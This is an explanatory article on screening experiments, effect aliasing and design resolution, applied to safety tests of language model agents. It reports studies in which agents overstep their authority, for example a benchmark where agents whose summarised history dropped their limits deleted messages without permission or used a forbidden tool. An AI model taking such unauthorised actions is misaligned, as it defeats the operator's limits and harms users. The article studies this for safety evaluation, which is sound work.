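# Effect aliasing and design resolution in screening experiments on language model safety

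## Settings, effects and interactions in a safety test

A screening experiment varies many factors at once, in a small number of runs, to find the few that substantially influence a result. Statisticians developed the method for farms and factories. It is relevant to safety tests of language models because a deployed model's behaviour also depends on how the operator sets it up. An operator writes a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message) and may supply tools (functions the model can call, such as sending an email or deleting a file), add retrieval (software that looks up documents and puts them into the model's input), or let the model keep a memory of earlier sessions. A model that behaves safely under one combination of these settings may not under another, and there are usually too many combinations to test them all. Testers can run a fraction of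 them instead, but this causes aliasing, which means that the effect of one setting can no longer be separated from the joint effect of others. Design resolution grades how badly a given plan mixes these effects.

Each kind of setting can have a large effect by itself. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same simulated high-stakes tasks with and without notes that the agents had written during harmless coding chores. Two Claude models took unsafe actions in under 1% of episodes without notes and in 35% to 81% with them, depending on the model and the task set. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that retrieval raised the rate of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B from 0.3% to 7.9%, even when the retrieved documents were themselves safe. The results of a follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), were more mixed. Irrelevant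 safe documents gave the safest behaviour in all five models tested, while documents on the topic of a harmful question made some models less safe and left others about the same.

It can also be hard to tell which setting caused a result. Suppose an agent refuses a harmful request in text and then carries it out through a tool. The tool may be the cause, or the system prompt may simply have lacked a safety instruction. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which studies this gap between text and tool calls, therefore ran every scenario under three system prompts: a neutral one, one with an added safety instruction, and one that encouraged tool use. A tester who does this is varying two settings in the same experiment, and the vocabulary of experimental design becomes useful.

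A *factor* is a deployment setting that the tester varies. Its *levels* are the values it takes. Two levels are usually coded as −1 for low or off and +1 for high or on. A *run* is one combination of levels, which the tester may sample as many times as the budget permits. Each added two-level factor doubles the number of combinations, so k factors give 2^k combinations, which is 8 for three factors, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty.

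The list of combinations grows faster when settings have more levels. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, varied 12 features of a test scenario, including stated goals, threats to the AI and the calendar date. Some features had two levels and some had eight, which gave about 7.4 million combinations, too many to run in full. The team drew the settings at random and collected 628,653 samples, an average of roughly 2,500 for each pairing of a model with a scenario.

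### Main effects and two-factor interactions

Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, give the standard definitions for two-level factors. Write y for the outcome of a run, here a rate in percent. The *main effect* of factor A is

ME(A) = (mean of y over runs with A = +1) − (mean of y over runs with A = −1),

where both means run over all the levels of the other factors. The *two-factor interaction* of A and B is half the difference between two conditional effects:

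INT(A, B) = ½ [ME(A when B = +1) − ME(A when B = −1)].

If A has the same effect at every setting of B, the interaction is zero and the effects of A and B add. Swapping A and B in the formula gives the same number.

A small experiment in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) shows why main effects and interactions are both necessary. It varied whether the system prompt and the user prompt were each neutral or security-minded, and measured recall, the share of true cases that the model catches. Gemini 3 Flash had a recall of 52.8% with both neutral, 67.4% with only the user prompt security-minded, 98.5% with only the system prompt security-minded, and 85.7% with both. The main effect of the system prompt is +32.0 percentage points. The main effect of the user prompt is only +0.9 points, because its security framing added 14.6 points under a neutral system prompt but removed 12.8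 under a security-minded one. The interaction is half of (−12.8 − 14.6), or −13.7 points. The published figure is −27.4 because it leaves out the one-half. Both conventions are common, so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

The −1/+1 code turns all of this into bookkeeping. To get the column of signs for an interaction, multiply the columns of its factors run by run. Any effect in a full experiment with k factors is then the sum of the outcomes with a plus sign, less the sum of those with a minus sign, divided by 2^(k−1). The same rule covers interactions of three or more factors. (In a regression on the −1/+1 columns, each coefficient is half of the corresponding effect.)

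### The FORGE-BENCH experiment

In September 2026 a team at Tencent's Zhuque Lab published an experiment with all eight combinations of three settings. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, wanted to know when an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many turns, oversteps its authority during a perfectly legitimate job. Their simulated environment, FORGE-BENCH, gives agents work such as sorting a mailbox, coordinating a calendar or migrating a dataset. The three factors are:

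- Goal pressure, P. Text in the system prompt adds urgency, such as a release window about to close. It does not change what the agent may do.
- Constraint degradation, D. At a fixed turn, the software around the agent replaces the history with a progress summary that keeps the objective and omits the limits on the agent's authority.
- Unsafe opportunity, O. Once the agent has completed the permitted steps, a tool appears that can carry out a forbidden action. The permitted route stays open.

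In the mailbox task, for example, the original instructions forbade the agent to alter, send, archive or delete any message before the user confirmed. The summary left out that instruction, and in one case the agent then deleted three messages.

Ying and colleagues call a failure "loss of control" and identify it by applying a fixed rule to the state of the simulated environment. A trajectory counts as a failure only if an unauthorised action had an observable external effect, so forbidden intentions and attempts that the system blocks do not count. They tested five models in six domains under each of the eight combinations, with five runs per model and domain, for 1,200 trajectories in all and 150 per combination.

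The counts below are reconstructed from the pooled rates that Ying and colleagues give for groups of cells, which determine the count in each cell. With O present, there were 28 failures in 300 trajectories under intact limits and 165 in 300 under degraded limits. Of the 165 failures, 74 occurred at low pressure and 91 at high pressure. The whole experiment had 87 failures at low pressure and 106 at high pressure, which leaves 13 and 15 for the cells with O present and intact limits.

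| Settings on | P | D | O | P×D | P×O | D×O | P×D×O | Failures of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 0 | 0% |
| P | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 0 | 0% |
| D | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 0 | 0% |
| P, D | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 0 | 0% |
| O | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 13 | 8.7% |
| P, O | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 15 | 10.0% |
| D, O | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 74 | 49.3% |
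| P, D, O | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 91 | 60.7% |

Each column of signs compares 600 trajectories with the other 600, so the effects follow directly from the counts.

| Effect | Failures at + less failures at − | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| O | 193 − 0 | 32.2 |
| D | 165 − 28 | 22.8 |
| D×O | 165 − 28 | 22.8 |
| P | 106 − 87 | 3.2 |
| P×O | 106 − 87 | 3.2 |
| P×D | 104 − 89 | 2.5 |
| P×D×O | 104 − 89 | 2.5 |

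Apart from O, the effects come in equal pairs because all four cells without O are zero. Only the four cells with O contribute, and the sign of O is + in each of them. Multiplying a column by O doesn't change its signs in those cells, so D and D×O must be equal. The zeros were close to certain in advance, because a failure requires an unauthorised action to take effect, and without O the agent has no such action to take. O is a *necessary factor*, meaning that the failure cannot happen without it.

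The main effect of D needs care for the same reason. Dropping the limits adds 45.7 points when the forbidden tool is present and nothing when it is absent. The main effect of 22.8 points is the average of the two, so it does not describe any agent that someone would deploy.

Ying and colleagues report the D×O interaction from the same data as +45.7 points, which is the full difference in differences, (55.0 − 9.3) − (0 − 0). The table gives half that, 22.8, because the definition includes a factor of one-half.

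The evidence for the effects of pressure is much weaker than for the others. If the 1,200 trajectories are independent draws, every effect in the table has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and all four effects that involve P lie within two standard errors of zero. The pooled figures also average over models that behaved differently. With D and O both on, pressure raised the failure rate of gpt-5.6-luna from 36.7% to 63.3% and lowered that of minimax-m2.7 from 86.7% to 80.0%. Failure rates differed even more between domains, from 2% overall in a task about optimising an evaluation to 39% in one about recovering a missing file.

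FORGE-BENCH codes its levels as 0 and 1, which is harmless for describing the settings but changes what a regression coefficient means. Rocke (2026), in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, recommends −1/+1 for most purposes and illustrates the difference with a three-factor experiment. Under 0/1 coding, the coefficient for temperature is 12, the change when the other two factors are low. The main effect of temperature, averaged over the levels of the other two, is 23. In FORGE-BENCH, the 0/1 coefficient for D is zero when all interactions are included, because degraded limits alone cause no failures, yet D has the second-largest main effect in the experiment under −1/+1 coding.

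### Changing one setting at a time

A tester also gets those 0/1 coefficients for single settings by starting from a baseline with everything off and switching on one setting at a time. Much safety research takes this approach, with good reason, because if only one thing changed, that thing caused the difference. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) varies only access to tools and keeps prompts and policies fixed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser likewise describe their method as altering "one variable at a time".

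On the FORGE-BENCH cells, the method would use four of the eight runs. The rate is 0% with everything off, 0% with pressure alone, 0% with degraded limits alone, and 8.7% with the unsafe tool alone. The tester would conclude that the tool carries a moderate risk and that dropping the limits from the summary is harmless. Adding up the separate effects, the tester would expect a rate of 8.7% with everything on, but the actual rate is 60.7%, about seven times as high. More samples would not help, because none of the four runs combines D and O.

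Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, illustrates this problem with a rabbit hutch. The hutch yields no rabbits when it is empty or holds only a doe or only a buck, and an experimenter who changes one factor at a time would give up at that point. Box also describes an experiment on bearings made by SKF, which tested all eight combinations of three factors. Bearing life rose fivefold when two of the factors, a heat treatment and a feature of the ring's shape, were increased together. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades without discovering this, probably, Box thought, because most engineers had changed only one factor at a time. A failure that occurs only when several settings are present together is a *conjunctive failure*. The FORGE-BENCH results are close to this pattern but do not fit it exactly, because of the 8.7% for O alone.

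A different baseline helps. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, starts from the full input and removes one piece at a time, such as the screenshot or the task history. In FORGE-BENCH, removing pressure from the all-on cell lowers the failure rate by 11.3 points, restoring the limits lowers it by 50.7, and removing the tool lowers it by 60.7. Ying and colleagues made one such change themselves in ten further domains, where restoring the limits reduced failures from 62% to zero. This approach does reveal the important settings, but the sizes of their effects are still hard to interpret, because the three reductions sum to 122.7 points when only 60.7 could be removed. The tester must also know beforehand which level of each setting is dangerous, and with a system prompt or a set of retrieved documents, that is often what the tester is trying to find out.

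A more serious defence of the method comes from Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer's *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, which studied adaptive plans, where the experimenter keeps each change that helps before trying the next. It compared these with balanced test plans in simulations built on 66 outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments, and judged them by the improvement reached, not by how well they estimated effects. A tester looking for the worst case has a similar aim. In FORGE-BENCH, such a tester would switch on O (8.7%), then add D (49.3%) and P (60.7%), reaching the worst cell in four runs. But this depends on the order, and only three of the six possible orders try D after O is on. A tester who starts with P, sees no change and switches it off, then does the same with D, ends at O alone and 8.7%.

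Varying settings together also requires fewer trajectories. In the full experiment, all 1,200 trajectories contribute to every effect, so each main effect compares 600 with 600. A one-at-a-time test with four runs would need 2,400 trajectories, 600 per run, for comparisons of the same size, and it still couldn't measure interactions. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, still recommends one-at-a-time sweeps as a first look when there are many parameters and little time. That seems reasonable, provided nobody treats a lack of change in such a sweep as proof that a setting is safe.

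### Testing a fraction of the combinations

A tester with three settings can easily run all eight combinations. With ten settings and 150 trajectories per run, as in FORGE-BENCH, a full experiment needs 153,600 trajectories for the same models and domains. Its 1,024 runs would let the tester estimate 10 main effects, 45 two-factor interactions and 968 interactions of three or more settings. Woods and Lewis call full designs wasteful because most of the estimates are for these complex interactions, while experience with physical experiments suggests that simpler effects usually matter most.

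The alternative is a fractional factorial design, a subset of the combinations that keeps the comparisons balanced. The one-at-a-time list also omits runs, but in a fractional factorial design several settings change between one run and the next, and every run contributes to the estimate of every main effect. In a recent example from model building, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five on/off changes to the design of a small language model, which make 32 combinations. The experimenters trained 16 of them, each with two random seeds, and could still compare average performance with each change on and off. However, they could not tell certain effects apart, because the columns of signs for those effects were the same in the 16 combinations they had selected.

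## How a fraction of the runs mixes effects together

Three factors are enough to show where identical columns come from. A tester who can run only four of the eight FORGE-BENCH combinations needs a rule for picking them. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2019) describes the standard rule, in which the tester writes out all four combinations of two factors, then sets the third factor to the product of their signs. Setting O = P×D gives the following runs.

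| Settings on | P | D | O | P×D | P×O | D×O | P×D×O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| D | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| P | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| P, D, O | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

The selection is balanced. Each setting is on in two runs and off in two, and each pair of settings appears once in each of its four combinations. But four runs are too few to estimate seven effects separately. The P×D×O column now holds only plus signs, so it can't be used to estimate that interaction. The other six columns form three identical pairs: P with D×O, D with P×O, and O with P×D.

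An estimate is a signed sum of outcomes, so two effects with identical columns share one estimate, of their sum. The estimate for P compares the two runs that have P on with the two that have it off. This difference includes the main effect of P and the full effect of D×O, because D×O also changes from − to + between the same two groups. D, O and their interactions with P are balanced across the groups and drop out. The estimate for P therefore has the expected value P + D×O.

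### The algebra of aliases

A tester doesn't have to compare columns by eye. Write I for a column of plus signs and PDO for the P×D×O column. Over the four selected runs,

I = PDO.

This is the *defining relation* of the fraction, the statement of which products stay constant over its runs. Any column multiplied by itself gives I, because both +1 and −1 have the square +1. Multiplying both sides by P gives

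P = P²DO = DO,

and multiplying by D and by O gives D = PO and O = PD. These equations hold between columns of signs. They do not mean that the effects themselves are equal, only that the four runs yield one number for both. The four combinations left out satisfy I = −PDO, so there P = −DO, and the estimate for P has the expected value P − D×O.

The same rule works for any fraction of this type, with the effect multiplied by every product in the defining relation and the squares deleted. *Chapter 6 Fractional factorial designs*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with six factors in 16 of the 64 possible runs. The designer holds two products constant, ABCE and BCDF. Their product, ADEF, is then constant too, so the full defining relation is I = ABCE = BCDF = ADEF. Multiplying A by each of these products shows that the estimate for A also contains BCE, DEF and ABCDF. Each further halving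 of the runs doubles the number of effects that share one estimate.

Wu (2017), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, calls Finney's 1945 work the pioneering study of such fractions and their aliases. For some years afterwards, constructing a fraction required finite geometry and Galois fields, so most experimenters could not use the method. The multiplication rule above comes from Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, and Wu thinks it did much to popularize the designs. Box and Hunter thought that assuming the unwanted interactions were zero was too strong for most practical work. They suggested instead that experimenters "tentatively entertain the possibility of negligible interactions" and check it as results come in.

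### The alias matrix

A more general formula covers designs in which columns overlap only in part. Let X₁ hold the columns of signs for the effects that the tester estimates, and X₂ the columns for the effects that the tester leaves out. Let β₁ and β₂ be the corresponding regression coefficients, which are half the effects. If the outcomes follow

y = X₁β₁ + X₂β₂ + ε,

where ε is random error with mean zero, and the tester fits only the X₁ part by least squares, the estimates have the expected value

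E(β̂₁) = β₁ + Aβ₂, with A = (X₁′X₁)⁻¹X₁′X₂.

A is the *alias matrix*. The product X₁′X₂ takes each pairing of a fitted column with an omitted one and counts the runs where their signs agree, less the runs where they disagree. When the fitted columns are balanced against each other, multiplying by (X₁′X₁)⁻¹ only divides these counts by the number of runs. Each entry of A is then the share of an omitted effect that ends up in a fitted one. For the half with PDO = +1, a tester who fits the mean and three main effects gets this matrix:

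| Fitted | P×D | P×O | D×O | P×D×O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| O | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the other half, every 1 becomes −1. Fractions built by the multiplication rule produce no other entries. Woods and Lewis explain that each omitted column in such a design is either orthogonal to all the fitted columns (agreeing with each as often as it disagrees) or identical to one of them, up to a change of sign. The matrix depends only on the choice of runs, so a tester can work it out before collecting any outputs.

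### The two halves of FORGE-BENCH

Because Ying and colleagues ran all eight combinations, their data show what a tester would have concluded from either half. The half with PDO = +1 has failure rates of 0% with pressure alone, 0% with degraded limits alone, 8.7% with the unsafe tool alone and 60.7% with everything on. The estimate for P is

½(0 + 60.7) − ½(0 + 8.7) = +26.0 points.

The half with PDO = −1 has 0% with everything off, 0% with pressure and degraded limits, 10.0% with pressure and the tool, and 49.3% with degraded limits and the tool. There the estimate for P is

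½(0 + 10.0) − ½(0 + 49.3) = −19.7 points.

In the full experiment, the main effect of P is +3.2 points and the D×O interaction is +22.8. Adding them gives 26.0, and subtracting the second from the first gives −19.7 (from the unrounded values).

| Main effect | Full experiment | Its alias | Half with PDO = +1 | Half with PDO = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.2 | D×O, 22.8 | 26.0 | −19.7 |
| D | 22.8 | P×O, 3.2 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
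| O | 32.2 | P×D, 2.5 | 34.7 | 29.7 |

A tester who ran only the first half would conclude that urgent wording in the system prompt is as dangerous as losing the limits on the agent's authority, while one who ran only the second half would conclude that it protects against failure and might add some to the prompt. The estimates for D and O are roughly right in both halves, but only because their aliases happen to be small.

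The error about pressure comes from the cells with the tool present. The first half has only two of them, one with no pressure and intact limits and one with pressure and degraded limits. The failure rate is 52 points higher in the second cell, and the four runs can't show which of the two changes is responsible. In the second half, these cells combine pressure with intact limits and no pressure with degraded limits, so pressure appears to prevent the failures that intact limits prevent.

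Someone who mistakenly blamed pressure might rewrite the prompt and leave the summary as it was. In a test on four other task domains, Ying and colleagues kept the pressure high and the tool available, and varied the summary. Agents overstepped their authority in 87% of trajectories when the summary omitted the limits, and in none when it kept them.

The same algebra does no harm in an example from Box and Hunter, who split a 16-run experiment with four factors into two halves. The main effect of the first factor was 5.4 in one half and 5.8 in the other. It was aliased with a three-factor interaction of only −0.2, so either half would have been enough. Halving a three-factor experiment is much riskier, because main effects are then aliased with two-factor interactions. According to *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946), aliasing leaves fractions of little use with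 fewer than five factors. Few statisticians would recommend either half of FORGE-BENCH, but larger screening experiments with very few runs mix main effects with two-factor interactions in the same way.

### Bias and noise

It is tempting to treat a surprising estimate as a fluke and collect more samples. For aliasing this doesn't work. Pashley and Bind derive separate formulas for the expected value of an estimate from a fraction and for its variance. The expected value is the main effect plus or minus its aliases, and the number of samples does not appear in it. For a half-fraction with four runs, the variance is at most

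¼(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ + s₃²/n₃ + s₄²/n₄),

where nⱼ is the number of samples in run j and sⱼ² is the variance of the outcomes there. More samples shrink this quantity towards zero and leave the aliases where they were.

With 150 trajectories per run and independent sampling, the standard error of the P estimate is about 2.3 points in the first half and 2.4 in the second. The usual 95% intervals run from about 21 to 31 points and from about −24 to −15. Both exclude zero, so each estimate would pass any ordinary significance test, even though the two have opposite signs. Both also exclude the full experiment's estimate of 3.2 points. The intervals are valid for P + D×O and P − D×O, respectively, but it is a mistake to read either as an interval for P alone. With 1,500 trajectories per run, the first standard error would fall to about 0.7 points, which would make a tester who misread the interval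 this way more confident in the wrong answer.

These standard errors treat trajectories as independent draws, although each group of 150 includes repeats of the same model in the same domain. Generalising to other models or tasks requires wider intervals, but widening them doesn't remove the bias.

Repeats are still useful because they measure noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* applied a standard method to the first of its two sets of training runs and estimated the noise in a single run at about 0.020 nats (the unit of the model's prediction error). With the repeats, the estimate fell to 0.0036 nats, which made several smaller effects distinguishable from zero. The 15 estimated effects also had a correlation of 0.996 between the two sets. But the second set used the same configurations, so any aliased interaction would recur along with the main effect, and agreement between the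 sets is therefore not evidence against aliasing.

The tester who wants more samples would do better to spread them over the missing combinations. Four runs of 150 trajectories use 600 in total. Running all eight combinations with 75 trajectories each would also use 600, and would estimate every effect with the same standard error as the half-fraction, about 2.3 points, but without aliasing. In agriculture or manufacturing, each run may need its own plot or batch, so leaving runs out saves money. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta (2024), in *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies*, remark that it would be extremely uncommon to repeat a half-fraction of three factors when one could run the full set. The mistake would be easy to make in a language model test, where the main cost is often sampling outputs. A fraction helps only if each new combination is expensive to set up, or if there are too many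 combinations to sample each even a few times.

Wu argues, contrary to the usual view, that aliased effects can be separated without further runs. His method replaces a main effect and an interaction with a single conditional effect, such as the effect of A when D is high. In a filtration experiment with four factors and eight runs, it reduced five apparently significant effects to three that were easier to interpret. The method selects the explanation with fewer effects, which is reasonable when the competing explanations differ in complexity. It would not separate the effects in the first FORGE-BENCH half. There, the effects of degraded limits and of pressure when the tool is present come from the same two runs, and both equal 52 points.

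### When aliased effects cancel

Both halves of FORGE-BENCH overestimate the effect of pressure. In a safety test, underestimating an effect may be worse. If a main effect and its alias are similar in size but enter the estimate with opposite signs, the estimate is near zero, and a tester screening for important settings drops the setting from further study.

Changing one number in FORGE-BENCH would make a half fraction hide two real effects. Suppose that pressure, with the tool present and the limits intact, had led to failures in 49.3% of trajectories instead of 10.0%. Adding either pressure or degraded limits to the tool would then raise the failure rate from 8.7% to 49.3%. The main effect of P and the D×O interaction would both be 13.0 points. In the half with PDO = −1, the estimate for P is its main effect minus that interaction, which is zero. The estimate for D is zero for the same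 reason. The tester would see two runs without the tool at 0% and two runs with it at 49.3%, and would conclude that only the tool matters. The run with the tool alone would correct this mistake, but it is in the other half.

More samples make this error worse too, because the interval around zero narrows and the setting looks more harmless. An estimate near zero from such a fraction can therefore show that a setting is harmless only if there is some other reason to think its aliases are small.

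*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* reports a test of five model changes in 16 configurations. One change, a gate on the attention layers, had an average effect of only +0.0018 nats, well within the noise. Because the design holds the product of all five factors constant, this estimate is the gate's main effect plus the interaction of the other four changes, and the paper notes that a small value could hide two large ones of opposite sign. When the experimenters added the gate alone to the unmodified model, a combination outside the fraction, the loss fell by 0.019 nats. The main effects and two-factor interactions estimated from the 16 configurations imply a change of about +0.001 for that step. The gap is roughly four times what the reported noise would predict, so some of the higher-order interactions mixed into the estimates are probably not negligible, though the 16 configurations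 aren't enough to identify which ones.

### Chosen and unchosen aliases

Statisticians often call aliasing *confounding*, a word that also describes the main problem of observational studies, where nobody assigns the settings. The two problems overlap, but a designer can choose which combinations of settings to run, and an observer can't. To estimate the effect of one factor out of three, Pashley and Bind suggest using the four combinations in which the other two factors are either both off or both on. The factor's only alias is then the three-factor interaction. In FORGE-BENCH, the estimated effect of pressure from these four combinations is +5.7 points, close to the full experiment's 3.2. But D and O always change together, so the tester learns only the sum of their main effects, 55.0 points. A tester who cares mainly about pressure might accept this, but one who wants to know whether to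 fix the summary or remove the tool should not.

Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta analyze both kinds of study using *contrasts*, which are weighted combinations of outcomes whose weights sum to zero. The estimate for P in each half-fraction is a contrast with a well-defined value, and the only doubt is which effect it measures. Looking at one contrast at a time is useful because a study may identify the effect that matters even if it can't identify every effect.

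Their main example is a change in Austrian unemployment benefits in August 1989. The government raised payments for workers with low earnings and lengthened the benefit period for older workers who had rarely been unemployed. The effect of longer benefits is aliased with any other change at that date in how quickly workers with steady employment histories found jobs, but not with a change that affected only low earners. Because the law set this pattern, the researchers could only identify it.

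Ordinary confounding is milder than aliasing. If a background variable tends to go with a treatment, researchers can compare treated and untreated cases that share the same value of it. If the variable completely determines the treatment, no such comparison is possible, and Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta conclude that no statistical method can control for the variable. Logs from deployed agents could have either problem. If operators usually, but not always, enable a deletion tool in sessions long enough to need a summary, an analyst can look for the exceptions. If the software enables the tool when, and only when, it has summarised the history, no session in the logs will have one without the other, however many sessions they cover. A tester with a simulated environment can create and run the missing combination.

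## Design resolution and the number of runs it needs

How much harm aliasing can do depends on which effects share an estimate, and a tester can work that out from the defining relation before running anything. Box and Hunter graded fractions by their *resolution*, the number of factors in the shortest product that stays constant over the runs. Both halves of FORGE-BENCH hold PDO constant, a product of three factors, so both have resolution III. (Statisticians write resolution in Roman numerals.)

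In a design of resolution R, the shortest constant product has R factors, so an effect of p factors is never aliased with an effect of fewer than R − p factors. Multiplying the effect by a constant product gives one of its aliases. This cancels at most p of the product's factors, which leaves at least R − p.

| Resolution | A main effect can be mixed with | A two-factor interaction can be mixed with | Smallest example |
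|---|---|---|---|
| III | interactions of two or more factors | main effects and other interactions | 3 factors in 4 runs |
| IV | interactions of three or more factors | other two-factor interactions and higher ones | 4 factors in 8 runs |
| V | interactions of four or more factors | interactions of three or more factors | 5 factors in 16 runs |

In a safety test, a resolution III design can make a nearly harmless factor look dangerous, as happened with pressure. At resolution IV, this error requires a large interaction among three or more factors. But a tester who finds a two-factor interaction at resolution IV may be able to narrow the cause only to a list of pairs. At resolution V, the tester can identify the pair if three-factor interactions are small.

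### Seven settings in eight runs

The three FORGE-BENCH settings leave out much of what an operator controls. Suppose a tester adds retrieval (R), memory (M), web access (W) and code execution (C) to goal pressure (P), constraint degradation (D) and unsafe opportunity (O). With two levels each, these seven settings have 128 combinations. Box and Hunter show how to study seven factors in eight runs. Following their method, the tester writes out all eight combinations of P, D and R, then gives each of the other four settings the signs of one interaction column: O = P×D, M = P×R, W = D×R and C = P×D×R.

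| Run | P | D | R | O | M | W | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

The shortest constant products, such as PDO and PRM, have three factors, so the design has resolution III. If interactions of three or more settings are negligible, the estimate for pressure has the expected value

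P + D×O + R×M + W×C.

Each of the seven main effects is aliased in this way with three two-way interactions, which accounts for all 21 pairs of settings. With higher-order interactions included, each main effect has 15 aliases.

If the four new settings made no difference and the failure rates otherwise matched FORGE-BENCH, these eight runs would contain each cell of the half with PDO = +1 twice. The estimate for pressure would again be 26.0 points, compared with 3.2 in the full experiment. A tester who suspected an interaction would now have three pairs to consider. Web access with code execution might seem at least as likely a cause as the pair actually responsible, since an agent with both can download harmful code and run it.

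An eight-run design can include at most four factors at resolution IV. *Tables of 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs* lists five factors in eight runs at resolution III, with every main effect aliased with at least one two-factor interaction. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026), which proposes designed experiments for finding out why computer vision models fail, incorrectly uses five factors in eight runs as its example of a resolution IV design that keeps the main effects unconfounded.

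A poor choice of products can also give a design lower resolution than its number of runs allows. *Orthogonal Arrays* (Lin and Stufken, 2025) illustrates aliasing with seven factors in 16 runs, where E = AB, F = BCD and G = AD. The products ABE and ADG are then constant, so the resolution is III. Setting E, F and G equal to three different three-factor products of A, B, C and D would give resolution IV with the same number of runs.

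### Designs of equal resolution

Resolution is the length of the shortest product, so two designs with the same runs and resolution can still differ in how many interactions they mix together. In *A Catalogue of Two-Level and Three-Level Fractional Factorial Designs with Small Runs*, Chen, Sun and Wu (1993) compare two resolution IV designs for seven factors in 32 runs. One has a single constant product of four factors, which leaves three pairs of two-factor interactions mixed together. The other has two such products and six mixed pairs. Statisticians usually prefer the design with *minimum aberration*, which has the fewest products of the shortest length and, if designs tie, the fewest of the next length.

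A tester who cares about particular interactions can instead count the *clear* ones, which are two-factor interactions that do not share an estimate with any main effect or other two-factor interaction. This count can favor a different design. For nine factors in 32 runs, the minimum aberration design has eight clear interactions, all involving the same factor. The next-best design by aberration has 15, which are all the interactions involving at least one of two particular factors.

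This is useful in a safety test when the tester already suspects that certain settings interact with others. FORGE-BENCH suggests that the unsafe tool and the missing limits are likely to do so. A tester with nine settings could assign those two to the favoured positions and estimate every two-factor interaction that involves either of them, again assuming that higher-order interactions are small. This is not possible in 32 runs with ten to 16 settings, because none of the resolution IV designs of that size has a clear two-factor interaction, as Chen and colleagues found.

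### The price of ten settings

The number of runs rises steeply with resolution. For ten two-level settings, with 150 trajectories per run as in FORGE-BENCH, the choices are:

| Design | Runs | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution III | 16 | 2,400 |
| Resolution IV | 32 | 4,800 |
| Resolution V | 128 | 19,200 |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | 153,600 |

The standard table from Minitab, a statistics software company, gives the same resolutions for the two smaller designs, with ten factors at resolution III in 16 runs and IV in 32. For resolution V, *Creating clear designs* gives 128 runs for nine to 11 factors. Groemping likewise reports in *FrF2.catlg128*, a software catalogue of 128-run designs, that the best designs for eight to 11 factors keep every two-factor interaction clear.

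The jump from 32 to 128 comes from the number of pairs. Ten settings have 45 two-factor interactions, so a design that separates them all from each other, from the ten main effects and from the mean must estimate 56 quantities, and it needs at least 56 runs. Fractions built by the multiplication rule come only in powers of two, and 64 runs are enough for only eight factors at resolution V. (Plackett-Burman designs, such as one with 12 runs, escape the powers of two but alias effects partially.)

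As factors are added, the number of runs needed grows much more slowly at resolution IV than at resolution V. Box and Hunter point out that 16 factors fit in 32 runs at resolution IV but need 256 at resolution V. A tester can also start at resolution III and raise the resolution later with a fold-over, if the first results justify the extra runs.

### Combinations that never occur

A fractional design can lead the tester to blame the wrong setting for a failure that appears in the data. It can also miss a failure completely, because the only combination of settings that causes it is not among the runs.

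Lin and Stufken describe an *orthogonal array* of *strength* t as a table of runs in which any t columns contain every combination of levels equally often. A fraction of resolution R has strength R − 1. Any two settings therefore appear in all four of their combinations at resolution III, any three in all eight at resolution IV, and any four in all 16 at resolution V.

Resolution III does not guarantee that every combination of three settings appears. In the eight-run design above, 28 of the 35 groups of three settings appear in all eight combinations, but the other seven groups appear in only four. P, D and O are one of these seven groups, so no run has degraded limits and the unsafe tool without pressure, for example. If the tester had set O = −P×D instead, the resolution and number of runs would have been the same, but no run would have had all three settings on.

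Suppose that failures occurred at a rate of 60.7% when P, D and O were all on and never otherwise. With O = P×D, two of the eight runs would have failures at that rate. The tester would notice the problem, although the estimated main effects of P, D and O would each be 30.3 points, twice their true size. With O = −P×D, no run would have all three on, so none would have failures. Neither more samples from those runs nor a cleverer analysis would reveal the problem. With no surprising estimate to prompt a follow-up, the tester would probably report that all seven settings were safe.

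Such gaps are fairly rare in larger designs. In the best 16-run design for ten settings, eight of the 120 groups of three settings each lack half of their combinations, so 32 of the 960 three-way combinations are missing. The tester cannot know beforehand whether a dangerous one is among them. A 32-run design of resolution IV contains all 960, but separating all the pairs takes 128 runs, so finding a three-way failure takes fewer runs than explaining it.

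As a precaution, the tester can also include one run with every setting at the level the tester thinks is dangerous, as in run 8 of the table. If the tester is right about these levels, that run includes every conjunction of dangerous levels. It does not cover failures that need some settings on and others off.

### A resolution V experiment on small language models

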